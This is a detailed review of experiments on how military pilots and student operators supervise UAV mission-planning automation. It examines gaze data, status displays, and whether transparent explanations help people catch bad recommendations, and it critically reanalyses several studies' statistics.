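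Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, used gaze to test whether pilots knew where a UAV was before they looked for it. Five military helicopter pilots, with an average of 2,265 flying hours, sat in a simulator of a single-seat attack helicopter, which they did not have to fly. They assigned 44 tasks to UAVs on a touchscreen map, starting with one UAV and working up to seven. Occasionally, a text on a side screen told them to look at a particular UAV. Pilots who knew where it was could look straight at it instead of searching.

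The researchers timed each response from when the pilot's eyes left the side screen to when they settled on the UAV. The median was 0.48 seconds with two UAVs, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. They had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven objects, but concluded that the limit was much lower because performance seemed to drop with a third UAV.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. None of the differences was statistically significant, and pilots were almost as fast with four UAVs as with two. The number of UAVs also rose during the session, so the effect of more UAVs is mixed up with the effect of practice. The researchers attribute some very slow responses with two UAVs to insufficient training. Response times varied more with six and seven UAVs than with three or four, which may mean that pilots usually knew where a UAV was but occasionally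 lost track of it altogether.

The pilots' eye movements are more informative than their response times. When pilots knew a UAV's position, their gaze jumped close to it almost at once. A common error was to look first at the wrong UAV, often the one they had dealt with most recently, before correcting themselves. When pilots were less aware of the UAV's position, their gaze wandered. One pilot looking for the UAV called White looked at three other objects on the map before finding it. That search took half a second, about the same as the median response with two UAVs, so it would have seemed normal from the time alone.

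The pilots had given each UAV its tasks, and the map showed all the UAVs the whole time, but the pilots still sometimes had to search. Showing a UAV on the map therefore does not ensure that pilots keep track of it. In a real mission, nobody would tell them to look. The researchers suggest that UAVs could announce by voice when they reach a destination, which would remind the pilot without requiring a look at the map. With seven UAVs, the announcements would compete with the radio.

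### A display that stays grey while all is well

A commander who cannot watch every UAV needs a display that shows where to look. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) designed one at the German Aerospace Center for fighter pilots who manage several UAVs with the help of a planning system. Their paper, *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, suggests the design could also suit ground stations and larger command aircraft.

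The display summarises the current plan in three bars. The top bar shows the expected success of the mission, and the two below it show compliance with the objectives and risk. Under the bars are icons for matters such as timing, resources and danger to the pilot's own UAVs. An icon is grey when nothing is wrong, yellow for a moderate deviation and red for a serious one. Clicking an icon opens details such as a timeline of each UAV's tasks. If the plan no longer works, the planning system offers alternatives, and the display shows their bars and icons side by side. In one example, a missile system appears beside an airfield that the UAVs are about to attack, and the pilot can compare two new plans on the map.

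Colour makes a pilot more likely to look at the right thing, since a red icon stands out even at the edge of vision. In earlier simulator studies of the same design approach, airline and drone pilots accurately identified abnormal system states. Grey is more ambiguous. If a UAV has stopped reporting, its risk icon could stay grey because the software has received no report of a problem, so this kind of display needs a separate sign for missing data.

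Pilots could misread the percentages. In one illustration, compliance is 60 per cent, risk is 80 per cent and expected success, shown above them, is 40 per cent. Ernst and colleagues describe expected success as the sum of the two figures below it, which cannot be literally true. However, 40 is the average of 60 and 20, the figure left after subtracting the risk from 100. If the software calculates expected success this way, it is an index, and a pilot would be wrong to read it as a 40 per cent chance of success.

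*Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes a workshop in which German Air Force pilots assessed a mock-up. The pilots liked the layout and thought the bars and icons made sense, but they found the breakdown of risk too detailed. They wanted more information on the map, and they disliked the text-based task schedule and would have preferred a diagram on the map. They also wanted to give the planner standing instructions, such as to keep half of the UAVs within a certain distance of their own aircraft. The workshop did not test whether pilots would notice a problem in time or choose the better of two plans.

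Fighter pilots took part in a test closer to this in Munich. *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025) compared two ways of helping a pilot assign tasks. In one, the software proposes a solution and the pilot judges it. In the other, the pilot decides first, and the software points out possible problems and suggests alternatives. The second way can make pilots better at detecting the system's errors, but it takes them longer.

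A likely reason is that pilots who have made their own choice can compare the software's advice with it. Suppose a pilot picks the UAV nearest to a bridge, and the software warns that another one is closer. The pilot has just checked the map and will probably notice that the software is using an old position. A pilot who receives the other UAV as a proposal sees the same map but has no particular reason to measure the distance.

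## Operators who must spot the wrong plan: experiments in the United States and Australia

A pilot who receives a finished plan may see no reason to look for flaws in it. Researchers in the United States and Australia have tested whether an explanation makes people check the plan. Participants sat at a desk and chose between plans, and the software recommended the wrong one in a known share of missions. This allowed the researchers to count how many wrong recommendations people caught. The Munich experiment on transparency reported only overall accuracy, which did not rise significantly.

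### Plan A, plan B and a message from the commander

In the American experiments, the participant plays an operator in charge of a mixed team of air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommends plan A and offers plan B as a back-up, and the operator chooses one. Plan A is better in five missions out of eight. In the other three, plan B is better because the operator has received information that the agent has not taken into account.

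Two scores measure how well the operator uses the advice. Correct acceptance is the share of good recommendations the operator accepts, and correct rejection is the share of bad ones the operator turns down. Calibrated reliance requires a high score on both.

An invented mission shows how a display could expose a bad recommendation. A fishing boat has stopped two kilometres off a naval base, and the operator has to send a vehicle to identify the people aboard. Plan A uses a UAV, and plan B uses a small uninhabited boat. The commander has told the operator that the fishing crew must not notice the surveillance, but the agent doesn't have this information.

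- With state and intention only, the display shows the UAV, its route and the goal of identifying the crew. Nothing on the screen conflicts with the message unless the operator happens to think of engine noise.
- With reasoning added, the display shows that the agent chose the UAV because it will arrive first, and that it gave noise almost no weight. The operator can now see that the agent has ranked the plans by the wrong standard.
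- With projection added, the display shows that the UAV will arrive in three minutes and descend to 200 metres for a clear picture. The uninhabited boat will take nine minutes but can take its pictures from a kilometre away. The operator can now judge whether plan B would work as well as why plan A would not.

The explanation helps only if the operator remembers the message and connects it with what is on the screen. It could also mislead the operator, because three minutes against nine looks like a strong argument for plan A.

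### Gains on both scores in the United States

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment of this kind for *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, using displays based on the levels of the SAT model. According to a review by van de Merwe and colleagues, participants accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones when transparency was higher. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar task in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, in which participants defended a base with a mixed team of vehicles. They compared three degrees of transparency and also found that participants chose correctly more often when the display was more transparent.

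Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, count both experiments among those in which accuracy rose without longer decision times or higher reported workload. They add that trust and usability ratings also rose.

Both experiments also told operators about uncertainty, such as the unpredictable effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite higher correct acceptance as a benefit of such information. This is a little surprising, because a statement of doubt might seem more useful for rejecting advice. Perhaps operators who knew which part of a plan was doubtful felt safer accepting the rest.

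With three bad plans in eight missions, one person's correct rejection score can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. A group average can take more values, but it still depends on a few missions, and one unusually obvious error could shift it. The share of bad advice was also high, and an operator who finds that more than a third of the recommendations are wrong has good reason to check the next one.

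### The Recommender

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has since run a longer series of experiments with a simpler task, using displays it designed in consultation with Australian defence researchers. The participant sees a map with a search area and two vehicles, and must choose the better vehicle. A program called the Recommender presents its choice as plan A and the other vehicle as plan B.

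Each vehicle has scores for travel time to the destination, ease of detection by others, and fuel consumption. Lower is better on all three, and each mission weights them differently. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain or storms, which change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its route. The following mission uses invented figures.

| | Weight | Uninhabited boat | UAV |
|---|---|---|---|
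| Time to destination | 40% | 20 min, plus 10 for a storm | 26 min |
| Discoverability | 40% | 30 | 22 |
| Fuel | 20% | 15 | 21 |

The UAV is the right choice because it is better on time and discoverability, which together carry 80 per cent of the weight. If the Recommender misses the storm, it will rate the boat better on time and fuel, which carry 60 per cent, and recommend the boat as plan A.

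The low-transparency display shows the original scores, the storm symbol and a table with taller rows for heavier weights. Participants have to do the sums themselves to find the error. Some experiments used a medium level, which added bars with the Recommender's final scores. A participant who has worked out that the boat needs 30 minutes would then see a bar marked 20 and know that something is wrong, but would not know what it is.

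The display with high transparency also shows how the Recommender reached each score, with a symbol above the bar for every condition it considered. If the Recommender left the storm out, the participant can see without doing any arithmetic that the storm is on the map but its symbol is missing above the boat's bar. If the Recommender miscalculated the storm's effect, the symbol appears with the wrong number, perhaps 4 instead of 10, and the participant has to compare the two numbers.

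Bad advice looks as tidy as good advice on this display. In the example, a green outline would mark the boat's time as the better one, and the table would label it "better". Anyone who read only the graph would see consistent reasons to choose the wrong vehicle.

The American agent made mistakes because it lacked a piece of information that the operator had, whereas the Recommender mishandles information that is on the screen for both it and the operator to use.

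### More good plans accepted, but no fewer bad ones

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had 131 students complete 200 of these missions each, half with low and half with high transparency. The Recommender was wrong in a quarter of them, and participants had 25 seconds to decide.

| Average result | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection | 72% | 73% |
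| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in correct rejection. In 100 missions, the average participant wrongly rejected ten or eleven good plans with the plainer display and about seven with the more transparent one. With either display, the average participant accepted about seven of the 25 bad plans.

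The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell good advice from bad (d′) from how strongly they lean towards one answer (c). If H is the share of good plans accepted and F the share of bad plans accepted, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. With high transparency, H is 91 per cent and F is 27 per cent, which gives z values of 1.34 and −0.61. That makes d′ about 1.95 and c about −0.36. A negative c means the operator leans towards agreeing with the Recommender. The published averages differ slightly because the researchers calculated each person's values before averaging them.

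So the students became better at telling good plans from bad, but also more inclined to agree. If d′ had risen to 2.15 and c had stayed at −0.25, z(F) would have been −1.075 + 0.25 = −0.825, and the students would have accepted about 20 per cent of the bad plans and rejected 80 per cent. With the actual c, the same calculation gives 75 per cent rejected, hardly better than with the plainer display, because the stronger tendency to agree offset nearly all of the gain.

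A tendency to accept recommendations is not necessarily a fault, although researchers often call it automation bias. When three recommendations in four are good and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the value of c that produces the most correct choices is ln(1/3)/d′, or about −0.5 here. The students' tendency to accept was weaker than that.

If accepting a bad plan is k times worse than rejecting a good one, the best value is ln(k/3)/d′. It is zero when k is 3, and about +0.6 when k is 10, which is a clear lean towards refusing. An operator at +0.6, with the same display and the same ability to tell good plans from bad, would reject about 95 per cent of the bad plans and about 30 per cent of the good ones. A helicopter commander who could lose the aircraft by accepting a bad route should be much harder to convince than a student playing for a bonus.

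### When a mistake costs more

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) examined whether people do become harder to convince in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. They used payments to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money.

When the risk was high, participants checked more often, reported more workload and rejected more of the bad advice. Transparency did not make their decisions more accurate, but it reduced checking and removed the extra time they otherwise took over risky decisions. Loft and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since participants reached equally accurate decisions with less effort. But the calculator was an independent check, and participants partly replaced it with an explanation from the same software that had made the recommendation.

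A later experiment did not replicate the effect of risk. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, marked each mission as low or high risk and told participants that errors on high-risk missions would cost them more of their bonus. This changed neither their accuracy nor how often they asked for a fuller explanation. The risk of losing money is a weak substitute for danger, so neither result is a good guide to how a crew under threat would behave.

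### Software that is nearly always right

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, varied how often the Recommender was right. Half of their 193 participants used a version that was 90 per cent reliable, and the other half used one that was 65 per cent reliable. Within each half, some participants had medium transparency and others had high transparency.

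Participants had to meet a stricter standard than in earlier experiments. An acceptance counted as correct only if the participant chose plan A and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. Sometimes the Recommender made an error too small to change the right choice, and a participant who accepted the plan without noticing the error got no credit.

People accepted fewer good plans when the Recommender was less reliable, but only with medium transparency. With high transparency, they could see how the Recommender had calculated a score, and could use its good advice even when it was often wrong. Across both versions, correct acceptance was 94 per cent with high transparency and 88 per cent with medium. High transparency also reduced the time taken for correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, and reported workload from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100. Trust depended on the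 Recommender's reliability, not its transparency.

High transparency did not protect participants against bad advice from the reliable version. Participants with that version rejected 65 per cent of the bad plans with high transparency and 67 per cent with medium. Participants with high transparency and the less reliable version rejected 76 per cent. This is probably because people stop checking a program that has been right many times in a row, even when the display makes checking easy. Gegoff and colleagues did not track where participants looked, so they could not tell whether people had skipped the explanation or had read it and missed the error.

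This result is discouraging because developers will try to make mission planners as reliable as possible. A commander may see one bad proposal after dozens of good ones, and will then be in the state of mind in which transparency helped least.

One way to counter this is to have the software indicate when it is less likely to be right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft showed half of their participants a label with each recommendation, rating the Recommender as either "highly" confident, which meant it was right nine times in ten, or "somewhat" confident, which meant six times in ten. Participants were more likely to miss a bad plan with the stronger label, rejecting 64 per cent of these compared with 74 per cent of those with the weaker one. They also accepted fewer good plans when they saw the weaker label. The labels changed how readily people agreed from mission to mission but did not improve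 their choices overall, and their effect was much the same whether transparency was low or high.

### Other tasks and less time

In an experiment published in 2023, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants other tasks to do at the same time. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, tested people who had to decide more quickly. In both experiments, transparency helped people tell good advice from bad, mostly because they accepted more good plans, and it also increased their tendency to agree. It did not remove the harm done by the extra tasks or the time pressure.

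So a transparent display may still be better when the operator is busy, but it does not make up for the workload. For a helicopter commander, who is often busy and short of time, this matters more than the result from students who could give the Recommender their full attention.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, high transparency led people to accept more good plans and decide faster. It also lowered their workload and increased their trust, usability ratings and tendency to agree with the advice, but it did not lead them to reject more bad plans. The pool appears to leave out at least one unfavourable result. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in an experiment published in 2021 by Adella Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency led people to reject fewer bad plans and made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Every earlier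 experiment in the pool had found that more transparency improved this ability.

### Where the two countries' results part

The Australian experiments mostly replicate the American findings on correct acceptance, workload, trust and usability, and in several experiments operators also decided faster. They do not replicate the finding on correct rejection. Three differences between the Australian and American experiments could explain why.

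The American operators had a piece of information that the agent lacked, and they could see that it was missing when the display showed the agent's reasons. The Australian participants had to find an error in an otherwise sound calculation, with no message to alert them.

The American agent was also wrong more often, in 37.5 per cent of missions compared with 20 or 25 per cent in most of the Australian experiments. The results with the less reliable Recommender fit this explanation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft say that transparency improved correct rejection in that experiment when reliability was low. The conclusion in the original analysis is more cautious, because the test for a combined effect of transparency and reliability was not significant (p = .12).

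The displays also differed. Gegoff and colleagues note that other researchers typically explained the agent's advice in text, whereas their own display used bars and symbols. A graph is quicker to take in, which may account for the faster decisions, but an operator who has to read a sentence may think about it for longer. Nobody has varied these three things one at a time.

### Letting people choose, and leaving out the recommendation

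People who skim explanations that are always there may read them more carefully when they have asked for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this idea with 73 students, then ran a revised version of the experiment with another 88. In some missions the level of transparency was fixed, and in others participants could choose it.

The students asked for high transparency in only 39 per cent of missions in the original version and 43 per cent in the revised one, although doing so carried no penalty. Thirty-three of the 161 never asked for it. Students chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, which is sensible, but a bad plan can also turn up in a mission that looks easy. Choosing the transparency level did not make them more accurate than having it fixed.

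The revised version also showed an effect of practice. High transparency made no difference for participants who had just started, but it made those in their last block of missions faster and better at telling good plans from bad (d = 0.60). People have to learn to read such a display, and a short experiment may end before they have done so.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students complete one set of missions with recommendations and one without. The students saw no extra information, a medium amount or a high amount. The researchers expected people to examine the information more closely and benefit more from it when they had no recommendation.

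Without a recommendation, people examined the information slightly more closely, and correctly judged whether it was accurate in 94 per cent of missions, compared with 93 per cent with one. But they chose the right vehicle less often, in 85 per cent of missions compared with 89 per cent. The extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. The experiment does not settle whether pilots do better when they decide first and the software then comments, as in the Munich test with fighter pilots, because here the software never commented.

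Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 with the medium amount and 15.7 with the high amount. The medium display gave the final scores without the steps behind them, so a careful participant had to rebuild the calculation to check it. Designers who explain only part of a result can therefore make it slower to check than if they explained it fully. More transparency made correct decisions faster only when comparing the high display with the medium one, and both were slower than the display with no extra information.

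In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust did not fit the Recommender's performance received a prompt to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not improve accuracy, but higher transparency did. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared people by how well they could focus on what mattered and ignore the rest. Transparency made those with good attention control more accurate but did not help the others. Its participants may be the same students as in the experiment without recommendations, in which Gegoff and colleagues measured attention control but published the results elsewhere.

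Military pilots are carefully selected and trained at length, so they may be among those who benefit. But a cockpit demands far more attention than a desk with one screen, and it is unclear whether this or the pilots' selection and training would matter more.

### A convoy and an ambiguous reason

Some explanations can make people check an agent's suggestions less. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied this complacency in two experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for targets. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes suggested another route, which they had to accept or reject. Different groups saw different amounts of the agent's reasoning. The main sign of complacency was accepting a wrong suggestion.

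In one experiment, participants had information only about the convoy's current route, and access to the agent's reasoning reduced their complacency. When the researchers added information that made the situation ambiguous, complacency returned, performance fell, and participants' trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

A true and relevant detail can make a decision harder without making it better. In a hypothetical case, RoboLeader recommends leaving the main route because of a reported ambush, and an operator who sees that reason can compare it with the map. If the display adds that the report is four hours old, the operator has to consider whether the attackers have left. With no way to find out, the operator may leave the decision to the agent.

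In the other experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Seeing the agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues suggest that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation. People who can compare both routes themselves depend less on the agent's explanation.

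This partly fits the Australian results. The high-transparency display gave people details they could check against the map, and they became better at telling good plans from bad. The ambiguous detail in the convoy experiment gave its participants nothing to check. This implies that a reason such as "missile launcher near the old route" is more useful to a helicopter crew if they can also see what is known about the detour. But the evidence is indirect, because the two convoy experiments had different participants and the Australian group did not vary how easily people could verify an explanation.

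### From the desk to the cockpit

These experiments differ from a helicopter mission mostly in ways that make the participants' task easier. The Australian participants knew that the Recommender could be wrong, had practised the task without it, and could see everything they needed to find an error on one screen. They still accepted roughly a quarter to a third of the bad plans. A helicopter commander has to look for errors while studying UAV pictures, and some errors will come from facts that are not on any screen.

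The choice was also simpler because there were only two plans, and plan B was right whenever plan A was wrong. A participant who found a decisive error in plan A therefore knew to choose plan B. A helicopter commander who rejects a plan may have to build another, as in the Munich campaign when the objective changed. The commander therefore has a motive that the students lacked for accepting a doubtful plan.

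A commander, however, has options that the students lacked. If he or she doubts the planner's detour, he or she can send a UAV to look, move the route by two kilometres or ask on the radio. An explanation that reveals a plan's weak point is more useful to someone who can fix it. Gegoff and colleagues recommend testing tasks in which operators can correct the plan. Such a test would need a third score for plans that people accept in part and improve.

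Students probably also differ from pilots in the knowledge they bring. General knowledge did not help in the Recommender task, because the stated scores and weights fully determined the right answer. A pilot, however, may distrust a route because of the shape of a valley, long before finding any error in the planner's figures. This resembles the American set-up, where the operator had information that the agent lacked and transparency improved correct rejection. Crews might therefore gain more from transparency than the Australian results suggest, provided that the display shows what the planner has taken into account and the crew has time to notice what is missing.

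The Australian participants also learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right. Over 100 or 200 missions, this gave them a sound basis for deciding how far to trust it. A helicopter commander seldom gets this feedback. If the crew takes a detour and nothing happens, they don't know whether the old route would have been safe.

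## US Army aviators whose workload rose with a transparent display

Most of the students in the desk experiments could give each decision their full attention, but a pilot usually has several jobs to do at once, and anything added to the screen competes for the pilot's attention. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied that situation with 24 qualified US Army aviators, who averaged 2,590 flying hours. The researchers, mostly from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, concluded that a transparent display had raised the aviators' workload and that Army cockpits should normally not have one. Their own table of averages supports that conclusion much less strongly than their summary does.

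### Four jobs and a workload limit

The aviators used a desktop program, not a helicopter simulator, to do four simple tasks that run at the same time and resemble cockpit work. The operator presses a joystick button when one of four lights comes on, retunes a radio after hearing the right call sign, uses the joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square, and switches pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks near a set level. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes the tasks in detail.

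Software could take over any of these tasks and give it back later. The researchers set it to score about 80 out of 100 on the lights, radio and fuel tasks and 85 on tracking, slightly better than a novice. Its help was therefore useful, but handing over every task at once was not always best.

The software chose tasks using IMPRINT, a workload model the Army had helped develop. Like the Munich associate system, the model estimates how much simultaneous tasks interfere with one another. The researchers had worked out a score for each of the 192 combinations of tasks, so the program only had to look up the score for the current combination. When the score rose above an upper limit, the software picked the task whose removal would help most. When it fell below a lower limit, the software picked a task to return, because people with too little to do become inattentive.

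In an invented example, the upper limit is 30 and the current score is 34. The score would be 24 without the radio and 28 without tracking, so the software picks the radio.

The program could also project the score five seconds ahead because it had the script of coming events. Cockpit software has no script and must infer workload from unreliable signs such as gaze or heart rate. The researchers deliberately left that problem out so they could study the moment when a task is handed over.

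### What the panel added

Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two kinds of handoff. With voluntary handoffs, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest giving a task to the software, or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator chose whether to do so. With forced handoffs, the software made the change, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse it.

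The opaque display had only these switches. The transparent display added a panel on the right of the screen with a graph of the estimated workload and the two limits that led the software to act. The panel also let the aviators adjust, to some extent, how the software made its decisions.

In terms of the SAT model, the switches already showed the software's state and, with voluntary handoffs, its intention. The panel added the software's reasoning and a very short projection. That reasoning was about the aviator, so a line above the upper limit explained why the software would take over the radio but did not help anyone tune it. The panel was both a display and a control, so any effect on workload could have come from reading the graph or from adjusting the settings.

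### The published conclusions

Vogl and colleagues took several measures each of workload, awareness and trust, and combined each group statistically. The workload group included two self-ratings, pupil size, heart activity, scores on the four tasks and the model's estimate. The table gives their conclusions. The effect size η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in a measure that is associated with the change of display or handoff, after excluding lasting differences between people. An η² of .35 means that about a third of the remaining variation is associated with the change.

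| Combined measure | Transparent display | Voluntary handoffs | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (p = .002, η² = .35) | No significant change (p = .205, η² = .07) | Significant (p = .006, η² = .29) |
| Situation awareness | Worse (p = .005, η² = .29) | Better (p < .001, η² = .58) | Significant (p = .012, η² = .24) |
| Trust | No significant change (p = .098, η² = .11) | Higher (p = .002, η² = .34) | Not significant (p = .131, η² = .10) |

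The interaction means that the display's effect depended on the kind of handoff. The researchers attribute the extra workload mainly to the transparent display with voluntary handoffs, where an aviator had a panel to read and suggestions to answer. They rank the opaque display with voluntary handoffs best for awareness and the transparent display with forced handoffs worst.

### A reversed sign

Before combining the workload measures, the researchers flipped the sign of every score on which a high value meant good performance, so that a higher number always meant more workload. A multitasking score of 0.83, for example, became −0.83. The next table shows these scores with their original signs, so higher is better in every row except self-rated workload and gaze.

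| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Lights (0–100) | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio (0–100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
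| Gaze on fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The aviators did not report a higher workload with the transparent display. Their ratings after each session averaged 61 out of 100 with both displays, and the ratings they gave every 30 seconds during the sessions did not differ significantly between displays.

Only two of the individual workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the score for the lights, differed significantly between the displays. In their summary, the researchers write that transparency made both worse, but according to their averages, it made both better. Their interpretation of the radio scores suggests that the averages are right. They reversed those scores too, and there they correctly treat more negative values as better when they conclude that forced handoffs disrupted communication. They probably overlooked the reversal when they interpreted the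 effect of the display.

A significant difference on the combined measure shows that the two displays had different effects, but the original scores are needed to see which display was harder to work with. The researchers built the measure with principal components analysis, which condenses overlapping measures into a few new ones. The direction of each new measure is arbitrary, since a version with all its signs flipped fits the data equally well. The combination to which the researchers assign the most workload had the lowest self-ratings after the sessions and the best scores for multitasking and the radio. Only the model's estimate of workload was highest for that combination, and this estimate did not differ significantly between displays.

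The improvements are not strong evidence for the panel either. If the difference in the lights score came from reaction time alone, it would amount to about a tenth of a second. The effect on multitasking efficiency (η² = .92) is far larger than a panel of this kind would normally produce. It may be partly due to how the program calculates the score, which Vogl and colleagues do not explain.

The awareness results contain a similar contradiction. Comprehension was better with the opaque display (0.78 against 0.70), and nearly all of that difference arose with forced handoffs. Projection was far better with the transparent display (0.63 against 0.29). The researchers credit the opaque display with better comprehension and projection in their summary, but also say in their conclusion that transparency supported projection.

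The awareness questions had little connection to a mission. One projection question was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which has little to do with foreseeing where a UAV or a threat will be. A comprehension question was which tasks the software had performed since the previous round. Aviators studying the graph when a forced handoff occurred may have missed the switch changing.

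The eye-tracking data better support the researchers' concern. With the panel on the screen, the aviators looked back at the tracking task about a fifth less often and at the fuel task about an eighth less often, both significant differences. The panel therefore seems to have drawn attention away from the tasks. Scores for tracking and fuel did not fall significantly in these short sessions, but the same loss of attention might impair a pilot flying low among power lines.

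### Who decides when a task changes hands

The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger, since they raised comprehension from 0.64 to 0.84 regardless of which display the aviators had. People are likely to remember which tasks the software has done if they handed those tasks over themselves. The same may have been true of the helicopter pilots who handled requests for UAVs in Munich, who seemed to remember the UAVs' positions better when they had chosen the solution.

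Deciding whether to accept a suggestion, such as one about the radio, took some of the aviators' attention, though. Their perception score, which the researchers measured by asking questions like which lights were on, fell from 0.64 with forced handoffs to 0.56 with voluntary ones.

The radio score was much higher with voluntary handoffs, at 69 against 44. The aviators may have handled the radio better, but the average would also rise if they handed the task to the software at the right moments, since the software scored about 80 when it did the task. Well-timed handoffs would still be a good reason to give aviators the choice.

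The evidence that trust improved comes mainly from where the aviators looked. Neither the display nor the handoff significantly changed their answers to the trust questionnaire. With voluntary handoffs, they spent less of their gaze time on the fuel task while the software was running it (13 per cent against 26), the only individual trust measure to differ significantly. Vogl and colleagues interpret less checking as a sign of better-calibrated trust.

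But less checking is an improvement only if the checks were unnecessary. The software was good but imperfect, so it was sensible to look at the tanks occasionally. Aviators who chose when to hand off the fuel task may also have done so when they were ready to ignore it, while those who were forced to hand it off had to find out what had just happened. The experiment did not measure how many of the software's errors the aviators noticed, so its results don't show whether they checked less because their trust was justified or because they were careless.

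### Opaque by default, with consent

The researchers recommend opaque displays for normal operations and handoffs that the crew starts or confirms. They would show explanations only during training, rehearsal and quieter phases of flight, or when a pilot asks. Software should take control without the crew's confirmation only in emergencies such as an imminent collision, and it should clearly justify doing so and let the crew quickly take control back.

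The evidence is stronger for the advice on consent than for the advice on opacity. Consent substantially improved comprehension with both displays. Comprehension was slightly better with the opaque display, which also left the aviators more glances for their other tasks, but they foresaw less with it and felt no less busy.

Vogl and colleagues caution that 24 people is a small sample, that ten minutes is too short for trust to develop, and that real displays offer many degrees of transparency between a full panel and none. They also note that the desktop program lacks the motion, stress and danger of flight. They want to repeat the work in better simulators and in the laboratory's research Black Hawk.

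The most important difference between the aviators and a commander with several UAVs is that the aviators had no plan to judge. They had no UAVs, and nothing the software suggested could send a helicopter within range of a missile. When the Munich planner proposes a detour, the reason it gives may include the fact that shows the detour is wrong. A workload graph can't expose a mistake with a fuel tank in the same way. Gegoff and colleagues found that extra information improved students' choices only when it accompanied a recommendation, and the Army's forced sessions had no recommendation to accept or reject. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about a separate panel that describes the software's inner workings, but it provides little evidence about a short reason attached to a proposal on the map.

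Getting consent is also harder in a cockpit than in a desktop task. The Munich associate system takes over when it estimates that the crew is too busy, which is also when the crew is least able to answer a request. An aviator who misses a suggestion about the fuel tanks in the desktop task loses a few points, but a commander who misses a suggestion to scout the next leg may fly into an ambush. The Army experiment compared two handoffs and did not include an intermediate one, in which the software announces a change and carries it out after a few seconds unless the commander objects.

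Explanations on request also have a weakness, because people must realise they need one. A pilot who does not suspect that a detour is wrong has little reason to open a panel explaining it. The students whom Tatasciore and colleagues allowed to choose their level of transparency were no more accurate as a result.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) describes an intermediate design for a controller's assistant. The display always shows what the automation is doing, what it proposes and who is responsible for each task, with a brief reason that the controller can act on. In workshops, expert controllers helped decide the limits on what the assistant may do, how far ahead it should give notice of a change, and which explanations it should leave out. Such workshops show what controllers would accept,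 but they don't measure whether the brief reasons leave enough attention for the traffic.

### What the reviews found about workload

A review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency generally helped awareness and performance without adding to mental workload, so the Army aviators would be an exception if they really did find the transparent display more tiring. The effect on workload varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display. The last factor fits the Army's panel, which was apart from the four tasks, so aviators had to look at it separately.

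A follow-up experiment in van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, involved collision-avoidance systems for ships. Transparency affected awareness and performance, but not workload. Participants in the Munich planning experiment also reported the same workload with both displays. The Army aviators' own ratings of their workload did not differ between displays either.

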